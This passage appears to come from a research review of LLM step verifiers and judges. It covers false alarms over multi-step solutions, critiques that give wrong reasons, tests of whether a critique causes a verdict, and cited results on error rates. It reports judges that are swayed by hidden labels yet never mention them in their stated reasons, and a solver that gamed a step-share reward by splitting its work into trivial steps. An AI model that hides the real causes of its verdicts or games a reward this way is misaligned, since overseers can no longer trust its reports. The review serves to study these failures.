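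The product removes the contradiction but keeps every mistake in the step verdicts, including verdicts that contradict their critiques. False alarms are a bigger problem because they add up over the steps. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, with independent errors, would reject about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

The error rates of real verifiers are high enough for this to matter. Rahman and colleagues labelled the 788 steps of 75 solutions themselves. A single verification matched their labels on 76% of steps, and a majority vote over sixteen verifications matched on 89%. If the disagreements on the other 11% were independent mistakes by the verifier, and equally likely on correct steps, only 31% of flawless ten-step solutions would pass. The actual loss should be smaller, because real mistakes probably cluster: a verifier that wrongly rejects one step tends to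 reject those that depend on it. But a model that reads its own step verdicts before giving an overall verdict can disregard a weak objection, which the formula can't do.

Multiplying step probabilities instead of labels still penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60. Taking the lowest step score gives 0.95, which reduces the penalty but makes the result depend on a single step.

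The repair also requires a decision about what counts as a wrong step. The verifier prompt in *OPV* (2025) treats a step as correct if a later step properly corrects it, and accepts a solution if its conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound. A rule that requires every step to be correct would reject a solution in which the solver makes a mistake and then fixes it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) marks a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. This doesn't change the product of the step scores, which the earlier error has already reduced to zero, but it would greatly affect their average.

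Sometimes the overall verdict and the step verdicts are about different things, so they should be allowed to differ. The verifier prompt that Rahman and colleagues use asks for a verdict on each step, and then "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so "incorrect" for step 4 and "Yes" at the end may both be true. Replacing the final "Yes" with the product of the step verdicts would change it from a judgment of the answer to a judgment of the reasoning. A developer may want that, but it doesn't correct a mistake by the verifier.

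When the verdict serves as a reward, the formula also affects what the solver learns. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that gave 60% weight to the overall verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. It did worst of the four rewards they compared. The solver learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps, and on one problem its solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. The product wouldn't reward this, because adding correct steps can't raise it and each one is another chance of a false alarm. It might instead encourage a solver to pack its whole solution into one step to reduce the number of checks. The solver did this under another of their rewards, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, but no one has tested whether it would do so under the product.

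### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Jin and Chen also checked whether a model that correctly rejected a buggy program had identified the bug. Each bug belonged to one of six types, such as missing logic, a wrong operator or a wrong value. GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known type and with the known symptom, such as incorrect output or a program that never stops. The explanation matched the bug type in 38% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 75% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of correct rejections, depending on the model and the collection of programs. It matched the symptom in 91% to 100%, but the symptom is easy to match because almost any rejection implies that the program gives incorrect output.

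The figures for bug types probably overstate the number of false reasons. In one example, a function should count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reaches 0, but its loop stops at 12. The model's explanation identified this condition and gave the correct one. However, it described the bug as missing logic, while the official type was a wrong value, so GPT-4o recorded a mismatch. The explanation would still have helped anyone fixing the program. Explanations matched the official type for 81% of "missing logic" bugs but named a different type for 55% of superfluous logic bugs. Part of this gap may come from models describing many kinds of bug as something missing.

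Comparisons of whole answers show a similar gap. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses from HelpSteer3, then compared the models' critiques with human ones. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The last two figures are above the 20% to 30% range in the paper's summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the critiques, including its own. In a check on 49 critiques, its grades agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

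A critique could count as flawed there without being false. In one example, a model chose between two messages to a friend who had lost his job. It preferred one for a minor reason of tone and missed what the human critic saw as that message's main fault, that it dismissed the friend's feelings. The paper still presents the choice as right. The equivalent for a step verifier would be rejecting step 3 of the shirt solution because it lacks a dollar sign.

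Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of possible answers. A model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, whatever it writes. They contrast this with solving mathematical problems, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer because so many answers are possible. But checking a mathematical step is more like choosing between two responses than solving a problem, since the step is either correct or incorrect. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that almost a third of right verdicts on MATH solutions came with a bad analysis.

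Asking for the location of the error makes a correct guess less likely. A verifier that correctly rejects a ten-step solution but picks the faulty step at random will be right only one time in ten. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) has a separate category, "inaccurate step identification", for verifiers that correctly reject a solution but point to the wrong step. They would get full credit on a yes-or-no test but get none on ProcessBench.

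## Does the written critique decide the verdict, or justify it afterwards?

A verifier that rejects a solution for a false reason may have had another reason that it never wrote down. It may have been heading for its verdict anyway and written a critique to match, contrary to what most readers of critiques assume. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* takes this view of models that judge subjective quality, citing earlier work in which the written reasoning often justified a biased decision instead of causing it. It is an open question whether this also holds for mathematical steps, where the reasons are easier to check.

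A verifier checking step 3 of the shirt solution, which claims that 40 / 0.8 = 48, might write "0.8 × 50 = 40, so the quotient is 50, and the step has 48" and then mark the step incorrect. If the critique decides the verdict, changing the critique should change the verdict, and the verifier should do worse without one. If the critique only justifies the verdict, the verdict should stay the same when the text changes, and an observer with access to the model should be able to predict it before the verifier writes its first word. The same verifier can do both, since it may need to write out a long integral before judging it, but not a sum of two digits.

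### How to test a critique's influence

The simplest test is to cut the critique short. An experimenter deletes everything after the critique's first sentence, adds the words "The step is" and reads off the verdict, then repeats this with longer and longer pieces to see when the verdict settles. If the verdict is already "incorrect" after "The step divides 40 by 0.8", the rest of the critique didn't change it. The rest may still give the true reason for the verdict, because the model may have worked out the quotient internally before it wrote anything. Results for flawed steps also need to be reported separately. Flawed steps are rare, so across all steps a verifier that tends to answer "correct" would usually give the same verdict after one sentence as after ten.

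A harsher test is to plant a mistake in the critique. The experimenter changes "0.8 × 50 = 40" to "0.8 × 48 = 40" and lets the verifier continue. If the verdict depends on the critique, the verifier should now accept the step. If the verdict was already fixed as "incorrect", the verifier should still reject it. However, the verifier may notice the planted mistake and correct it in the next sentence, which would leave the verdict unchanged even if it depends on the critique. The experimenter therefore has to read the continuation or require the verdict immediately after the planted mistake. Even if the verdict does follow the planted text, this shows only that a critique can change the verdict, using a critique the verifier would never have written itself.

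An experimenter can also try to predict the verdict before the verifier writes its critique. One way is to put "The step is" directly after the step and compare the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" with the verdict that the verifier gives after a full critique. Another is to train a small classifier on the verifier's internal activations to predict that verdict. Agreement on easy steps means little, since a competent verifier would get those right either way. It is stronger evidence that the critique justifies a verdict already reached if it occurs on steps that the verifier often gets wrong, especially if the mistakes can be predicted before the critique.

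None of these tests can find a cause that the critique leaves out. To find one, the experimenter adds a cue, such as a claimed author or a grade that someone supposedly gave, and runs the verifier again with the cue reversed. If the verdict changes, the cue influenced it, because nothing else is different, and a critique that doesn't mention the cue has left out a cause of the verdict. However, the cue may have influenced the verdict through the critique. A note that a professor wrote the solution might make the verifier judge each step leniently, find nothing wrong and conclude "correct" from that. The critique would then decide the verdict without mentioning the note.

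These tests come from research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces them to two groups in 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models often rely on hidden cues and omit them from their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues proposed measures of faithfulness, one based on making the model answer early and another on tracking its confidence as it reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reasoning models, which think at length before they reply, also seldom revealed a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer.

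*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. A second model receives the reasoning and must reach an answer by following it alone, or reply that it found none. This catches reasoning that doesn't support the answer, but a good rationalization would pass, because the model wrote it to fit the answer.

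A limited search found no published use of these tests on a generative step verifier, although the format makes them easy to run. In the training data that Khalifa and colleagues made for ThinkPRM, the same three words precede every verdict, so an experimenter can cut a critique off anywhere and add those words to get a verdict. However, the verifier reads its earlier critiques when it writes the next one, so a mistake planted in the critique of step 2 could also change the verdict on step 3. Rahman and colleagues came closest to a cue test when they found that a reference answer pulled step verdicts towards agreement with the final answer. A full cue test would also count how many critiques mentioned the reference answer's influence. The evidence below comes from models that judge whole texts, most of which compare two at a time.

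### Cues that move the verdict and go unmentioned

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the cue test on six judge models. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing set. Each text carried an invented label, such as a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (an expert, an ordinary person or a language model). Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and each time chose the better text and gave a short reason.

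For the date labels, the table gives the shift, which is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. It also gives the share of reasons that mentioned the date.

| Judge | Explanations: shift | Explanations: mentions | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
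| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing and never mentioned the date. On the factual questions, a judge could reasonably prefer the newer text because an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but it should then give that as its reason, and four of the six never did. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their reasons and were swayed as much as the others, so admitting the influence didn't reduce it, though it would at least have let a reader discount the verdict. Labels for the kind of author had smaller effects, around 6 or 7 points for several judges on the factual questions, and the judges almost never mentioned them in their reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had reported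 the same pattern a few months earlier.

The study has a limitation that matters for step verifiers. The judge's reply gave the chosen text before the reason, so any judge's reason would have been a justification of a choice already made. The results show that judges leave out a cause of their verdicts, but not how often they would have done so if they had written the critique first.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used cues closer to those a step verifier might meet. Its judges inspected the record of an AI agent's work, and the cue was a claim about that work. A claim that something was present swayed them far more than a request to check for it. The effect was largest when the claim was attributed to a domain expert and smallest, though still substantial, when it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge. On four of five datasets, a claim that the work had failed overturned more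 correct verdicts than a matching claim that it had succeeded. A claim in the middle of the record had about half the effect of the same claim in the instructions, which is still a large effect if a solver can write "this was confirmed above" into its own solution and a verifier takes it as evidence.

### Judges of summaries under true, false and empty labels

Tapwal and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the label from that of the text. They had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judge pairs of summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively.

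Each judge worked under five conditions. It saw no labels; "true" labels marking summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as that of an older extraction program; the same labels reversed; a credible-looking but empty placebo badge; or the reversed labels followed by a correction. (Since one model wrote both summaries, no labelling was really true.) These are the numbers of times, out of 1,000, that the judges chose summary 1 when they gave a verdict with a short explanation:

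| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Reversed labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The swings are far larger than chance would explain. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 comparisons chance would move a count by only about 30 either way. The cause of the swings is less clear. If the judges had followed the label's meaning, reversing it should have moved them to summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. The presence of labels evidently mattered much more than their content. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the reversed-label counts as negligible anchoring in their main results but as strong anchoring in their appendix. In a further test with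 two identical summaries under different labels, the judges declined to choose at least 976 times in 1,000. So a label doesn't seem to create a preference between identical texts, though it may tip the choice when texts differ slightly.

Telling the judges that the labels had been wrong made them change 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some of these changes probably happened because any correction prompts a model to reconsider. The experiment didn't include a correction about something trivial for comparison.

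The explanations changed as well. Among the pairs where the verdict was the same with and without reversed labels, the reported average distance between the two explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is $(1 - \cos)/2$, where $\cos$ measures how closely the numerical representations of two texts align, so 0.75 would need a cosine of −0.5, which seems unlikely for two explanations of the same choice. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. A more informative measure is how often the new wording leaned towards the label, which was about 43% of explanations from Mistral, 25% to 35% from Llama, and 10% or fewer from the other three.

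Padding one summary with redundant text shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. Asking the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised these figures to 9 to 14 points and 48% to 70%. A list of criteria apparently gives a judge more ways to justify a verdict it has already reached. But the printed prompt for this version still puts the verdict before the explanation, so it may not have made the judge reason first.

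The proposed repair, Proof-Before-Preference, puts the evidence first. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and cannot revise them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. Labels hardly changed the outcome, and padding moved it by at most 2 points. However, the judge called more than 80% of pairs ties. That was right for these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable without being useful. The judge is also only told to rely on the notes. The printed template still contains the document and both labelled summaries, so the model can consult them while it scores. Giving the scoring model only the notes would ensure that the verdict came from them, although a label could still have influenced what they contained.

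Tapwal and colleagues also give a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

where $r$ is the ranking, $X$ the evidence in the texts and $e$ the explanation. This is an odd requirement for a critique that is supposed to decide something. Suppose a verifier notices the slip in step 3 of the shirt solution in 70% of its runs, and rejects the step exactly when its critique names the slip. Its probability of rejecting is 0.7 overall but 1 given a critique that names the slip, so the equation fails even though the critique fully decides the verdict. A verifier that tossed a coin and attached an unrelated critique would satisfy it. The experiments don't depend on this definition. They test whether irrelevant labels leave the ranking and the explanation unchanged, which the paper treats as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

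### Local verdicts that echo a settled preference

A judge that breaks its assessment into parts may also write those parts to fit its verdict, even though it looks more trustworthy than a judge that gives only a verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two responses, A and B. The judge lists criteria, gives a local verdict on each (A, B or tie), and then states its overall preference. If training rewards only the overall preference, the judge can choose a response for its length or style and then favour it on every criterion. Similarly, a step verifier could decide from the final answer that a solution is wrong, and then find a step to blame.

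Their main evidence comes from the training of 4-billion-parameter judges. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned human feedback into reference assessments and compared the judges' output with them.

| Training | Overall preference right | Criteria agree with human ones | Local verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model only | 72.8% | 30.2 | 58.6% |
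| Then rewarded for the overall preference | 74.9% | 27.4 | 54.3% |
| Full method without the blind check | 75.6% | 32.5 | 56.5% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 35.3 | 65.8% |

Rewarding the overall preference made it more accurate but made the local verdicts less accurate, which would be unlikely if the preference depended on them. The blind check also suggests that the preference depends little on the local verdicts, since it raised their accuracy by more than nine percentage points but the preference's by only about one. However, the local verdicts could have become less accurate for reasons other than echoing the preference. It would be more direct to measure how often every local verdict favours the overall winner, before and after training.

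The blind check uses a separate model that Chen and colleagues call a probe. (It isn't a classifier on activations.) The probe sees the user's request, the two responses and a single criterion. It doesn't see the other criteria, the judge's local verdicts or its overall preference. In training, the judge earns a reward equal to the share of its local verdicts that match the probe's:

$$R_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i^{p}],$$

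where $m$ is the number of criteria, $\ell_i$ the judge's verdict on criterion $i$ and $\ell_i^{p}$ the probe's. If a judge awards all four of its criteria to A and the probe returns A, A, tie and B, the reward is 0.5. Chen and colleagues freeze the probe before this stage so that the two models can't drift into agreement. They also found that a trained probe with 4 billion parameters worked better than an untrained one with 32 billion.

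The probe isn't given the judge's preference, but it could still have the same bias. It is given both responses in full, so it could favour one of them overall and let that affect its local verdicts. Its training examples also came from a larger model that wrote its local verdicts and overall preference together, and Chen and colleagues kept only the examples in which that preference matched the label in the source dataset. If the larger model's local verdicts followed its overall preference, the probe may have learned the same habit.

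A probe can be blinded more effectively when it judges steps than when it judges criteria. A step's correctness depends on the problem and the steps before it, so a probe for step 3 could be run without the later steps or the final answer. Its verdict then couldn't reflect a judgement about how the solution ended. The reward formula would be the same, with steps in place of criteria.

### Judging without an explanation

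If critiques matter, forbidding them should change the verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. In the standard setup it explained itself first and then gave its verdict. In the other it gave only the verdict. Their measure of instability for a question is the share of pairs on which the two orders didn't produce mirror-image verdicts:

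$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}],$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first, −1 if it prefers answer $j$, and 0 for a tie. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six. The table shows the average instability of five of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
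|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set and seven on the hard one. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation while the best ones can do without it on hard comparisons. The results for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini, which is not one of the strongest models, was more consistent without explanations on both sets, and a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters barely changed on either. The comparison is not very informative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 because both reason at length before they reply, so the instruction removed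 the visible explanation but probably left most of the thinking.

Feng and colleagues measured how removing the explanations changed consistency, but not how it changed accuracy. Across the thirteen judges, the less stable ones tended to make more errors (a rank correlation of 0.89 on the RewardBench2 benchmark), but that compares different models, not one model with and without a critique. For step verifiers, the comparisons by Rahman and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues do address accuracy, and their results were mixed.

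Forbidding critiques changes what many judges decide, which suggests that writing them affects the verdict. This doesn't show that the reasons stated in the critiques cause the change. Writing gives a model more computation before the verdict, and any sufficiently long text on the topic might have some of the same effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing critiques with text of the same length that doesn't assess the answers.

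In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced instability by 16.1% on the hard set. Without a fixed list, then, judges seem to vary their criteria with the answers they are comparing. They may be looking for reasons to support a preference, but an inconsistent judge with no preference would also vary its criteria, so the result is at most weak evidence that the critique justifies the verdict afterwards.

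### What an unfaithful critique is good for

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the critique decided the verdict. If the critique of step 3 states that 0.8 × 50 = 40, anyone can check this, and a student who wants to fix the solution needs only the right quotient. People judge mathematical proofs the same way, by whether the argument holds, however the mathematician came to believe the theorem. A critique that points out a checkable error is useful even if it is a rationalization, so a developer who wants only such critiques can test whether they are correct without testing whether they are faithful.

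Critiques can mislead a developer who is trying to find out why a verifier is wrong. When the verifier that rejects every solution without a dollar sign at the end rejects a correct one, it still has to produce a critique, which may describe a nonexistent error in the division. The critiques never mention the dollar sign, so a developer who reads them will conclude that the verifier is bad at division, train it on more arithmetic and find that the false alarms continue. Marioriyad and colleagues likewise report that someone who looked for bias in their judges by reading the stated reasons would have missed nearly all of it, whereas swapping labels revealed it at once. For diagnosis, changing the solution and observing the verdict therefore gives better evidence than any critique.

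Approvals are harder to assess than rejections. A rejection usually points to something in the step that a reader can check without trusting the verifier. An approval such as "I recomputed the quotient and it matches" gives the reader nothing similar to check. Its value depends on whether the verifier reached its verdict by recomputing the quotient and would have objected to a different result. An approval can therefore be right about the step without being evidence that the verifier checked it.

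## Why do critics report errors in correct steps?

When a verifier rejects a correct step, the fault it names either doesn't exist or doesn't make the step wrong.

The clearest early evidence comes from tasks where a short program can settle whether a fault is real. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on several such tasks, including graph colouring, in which each point of a network gets a colour and no two linked points may share one. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%). In a closer analysis of 100 correct colourings, 72 of its critiques cited links that didn't exist, 29 misstated the colour of a point, and 2 did neither. Occasionally GPT-4 reversed the rule and objected that two linked points had different colours.

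GPT-4 was released in 2023, and it wrongly rejected fewer colourings (60.2%) when told to think step by step first. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of current verifiers, but newer models still report nonexistent errors of the same kinds.

### Kinds of invented error

Correcting step 3 of the shirt solution to 40 / 0.8 = 50 leaves the solution with no errors, but a verifier can still object to it. The table gives five invented objections to correct steps, and a sixth to a correct step that follows a wrong one.

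| Kind | Correct step | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | 40 / 0.8 = 50. | "0.8 × 50 is 45, so the quotient is wrong." |
| Misread text | The sale price is 80% of the original price. | "The problem gives 40 dollars as the original price." |
| Added requirement | The original price was 50 dollars. | "The answer leaves out sales tax." |
| Needless justification | The original price is 40 / 0.8. | "The step doesn't show that 0.8 is not zero." |
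| Unusual but valid method | 40 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth is 10 and the price is 50. | "Undoing a discount requires dividing by 0.8." |
| Blame carried over | 20% is one fifth. | "The step before this one was wrong, so this one is too." |

Arithmetic mistakes are the easiest kind of critic error to measure. Stechly and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When they gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24, it calculated the right value for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some that it had evaluated correctly. In a separate test, step-by-step reasoning cut wrong rejections from 20.7% to 4.3%.

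Misreadings and added requirements are common when language models review code. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1% of them, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 11.7% it misread an actual requirement. In another 13.2%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to". Complaints about speed, style or rounding were rare.

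In the largest group, 48.2%, the critic claimed that the program's logic was wrong or missing a step, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. These objections are hard to refute, and they are too vague to place easily in the table. A critic who had to supply a witness, as in the experiment by Marro and colleagues, could not have made most of them.

When a strong model wrongly rejects advanced proofs, it is usually because it demands unnecessary justification. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, and they attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. In their example, a verifier rejects a sound argument about stability because the argument uses a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Their verification prompt partly encourages this strictness, since it tells the model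 to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it, and to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified.

The same prompt instructs the model to accept valid methods that differ from the expected one, but verifiers still reject some of them. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs, five of them because they did not use its version of a definition. One such error concerns the Borel sets, the standard family of sets on the real line to which mathematicians assign a length. Open and closed intervals generate the same family, but a verifier that expects open intervals may reject a proof that uses closed ones.

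Critiques that blame a step for an earlier mistake are harder to classify, because benchmarks differ on whether a valid step that builds on a mistake, such as the subtraction 48 − 40 = 8 after the faulty division, is itself wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error and separates it from mistakes made within a step. *Hard2Verify* counts it as incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as incorrect if it uses the mistake to advance the argument, but not if it only restates where the argument stands.

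A verifier that rejects the subtraction is right under the first two conventions and probably under the third, but a benchmark that judged each step in isolation would count this as a false alarm. Rejecting "20% is one fifth" is wrong under all of the conventions, because that step doesn't use the wrong number. A verifier that writes its critiques in sequence may be prone to this mistake because its objection to the previous step is still in its context.

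### How asking for faults raises the number of rejections

The table shows how Jin and Chen's five models did on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Each cell gives three percentages, which are the results with prompts for a verdict only, for a verdict and an explanation, and for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
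| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 |

Asking GPT-4o for more than a verdict helped it catch some bugs but made it wrongly reject many more correct programs. With the verdict-only prompt, it wrongly rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 buggy ones. When it also had to explain its verdict, it caught those 4 but wrongly rejected about 53 more correct programs. Asking for a fix as well added another 24 wrong rejections, with no buggy programs left to catch. On MBPP, a larger set of beginners' programming tasks, asking for an explanation helped it catch 19 more buggy programs but made it wrongly reject about 196 more correct ones.

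Every prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanations can't have caused GPT-4o's extra rejections. The request to explain must have made it stricter on its own.

Whether a verifier rejects a correct step can depend both on how well it tells correct steps from wrong ones and on how much doubt it needs before it rejects one. Suppose it estimates the chance that a step is wrong and rejects the step if the estimate exceeds 50%. If an instruction to look for faults lowers this threshold to 20%, the verifier will catch more wrong steps but also reject more correct ones, even though it is no better at telling them apart.

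Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, has a standard measure of the ability to tell the two groups apart:

$$d' = z(\text{share of buggy programs rejected}) - z(\text{share of correct programs rejected}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. A value of 0 means that the model is guessing, and a shift in the threshold alone leaves $d'$ unchanged. For Gemini, the table's figures give 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 under the three prompts. For Claude, they give 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9, but the increase rests on three buggy programs. Llama's value fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and then recovered slightly to 0.5. The measure is undefined for GPT-4o once it stops accepting any buggy programs. Overall, the longer prompts changed how readily the models rejected programs much more than how well they judged them.

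It is less clear why asking for an explanation or a fix would lower the threshold for reporting an error. One possible reason is that the longest prompt asks for a reason and a repair only after a "no", so a model that tends to fill in every part of a form might answer "no" more often. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's wrong rejections also more than doubled under the middle prompt, which asks for an explanation after either verdict. Under the same prompt, Mistral accepted more than twice as many buggy programs. The effect of asking for an explanation therefore varies by model, and developers have to measure it for their own verifier.

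Training can also shift the threshold, and a verifier trained mostly on flawed work evidently becomes more likely to reject valid work. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on difficult proofs that experts had annotated, most of which contained errors. Adding more of these proofs raised the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. The share of valid proofs accepted rose to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs rejected fell slightly to 77.0%. The test contained only 94 proofs, but the rise of almost 25 points in valid proofs accepted is too large to be due to chance alone.

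### False-alarm rates of step verifiers and proof checkers

False-alarm rates on ProcessBench vary widely between models. In results listed in *FreePRM* (2025), Llama-3-8B accepted only 7.8% of the flawless solutions to grade-school problems, while the larger Llama-3-70B accepted 96.9%. But Llama-3-70B found the first error in only 35.7% of the flawed solutions. On the hardest of the four problem sets, it accepted 91.7% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in 11.2% of the flawed ones.

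More recent results resemble those of the larger model. The language-model judge in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does worse on flawed ProcessBench solutions than on flawless ones, and the weaker verifiers in *Hard2Verify* mark nearly every step as correct. The next table gives rates from *Hard2Verify*, which uses step-by-step solutions to olympiad-level problems, and from Kong and colleagues' test of whole university-level proofs. The percentages of flawed olympiad steps that verifiers accepted are calculated from published averages.

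| Verifier | What it judged | Correct ones rejected | Flawed ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Olympiad steps | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Olympiad steps | 10.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | University proofs | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | University proofs | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | University proofs | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | University proofs | 3.6% | 62.1% |

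Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B only outputs scores, so its false alarms come without critiques. The rates for proofs are probably higher than in ordinary use because the set over-represents proofs that are hard to judge. A verifier also has many more chances to report an error in a whole proof than in a single step.

Models that write proofs well may be especially strict when they check them. On the subset of problems at doctoral qualifying exam level, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort wrote the best proofs but accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs it checked, compared with 96.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Across eleven models, better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer valid ones, but that correlation was weaker (−0.49) and could easily be chance with so few models.

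### What length does to a small error rate

False alarms add up over the steps of a solution if a single rejected step is enough to reject the whole. For a verifier that wrongly rejects a share $\alpha$ of correct steps, with independent errors, the chance of rejecting a flawless solution of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n.$$

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and it rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It will then reject a flawless twenty-step solution with probability $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. The same verifier would reject 14% of flawless five-step solutions and 78% of flawless fifty-step ones. To reject fewer than 10% of flawless twenty-step solutions, it could wrongly reject only about one correct step in 190.

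The results from *Hard2Verify* can be used to test the assumption that errors on different steps are independent. The benchmark averages 9.3 steps per solution (1,860 steps in 200 solutions). GPT-5 accepted 94.35% of the correct steps, so with independent errors it would have accepted about 58% of flawless solutions of that length, but it accepted 85.71%. Under the same assumption, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B would have accepted about 36%, but it accepted 55.56%.

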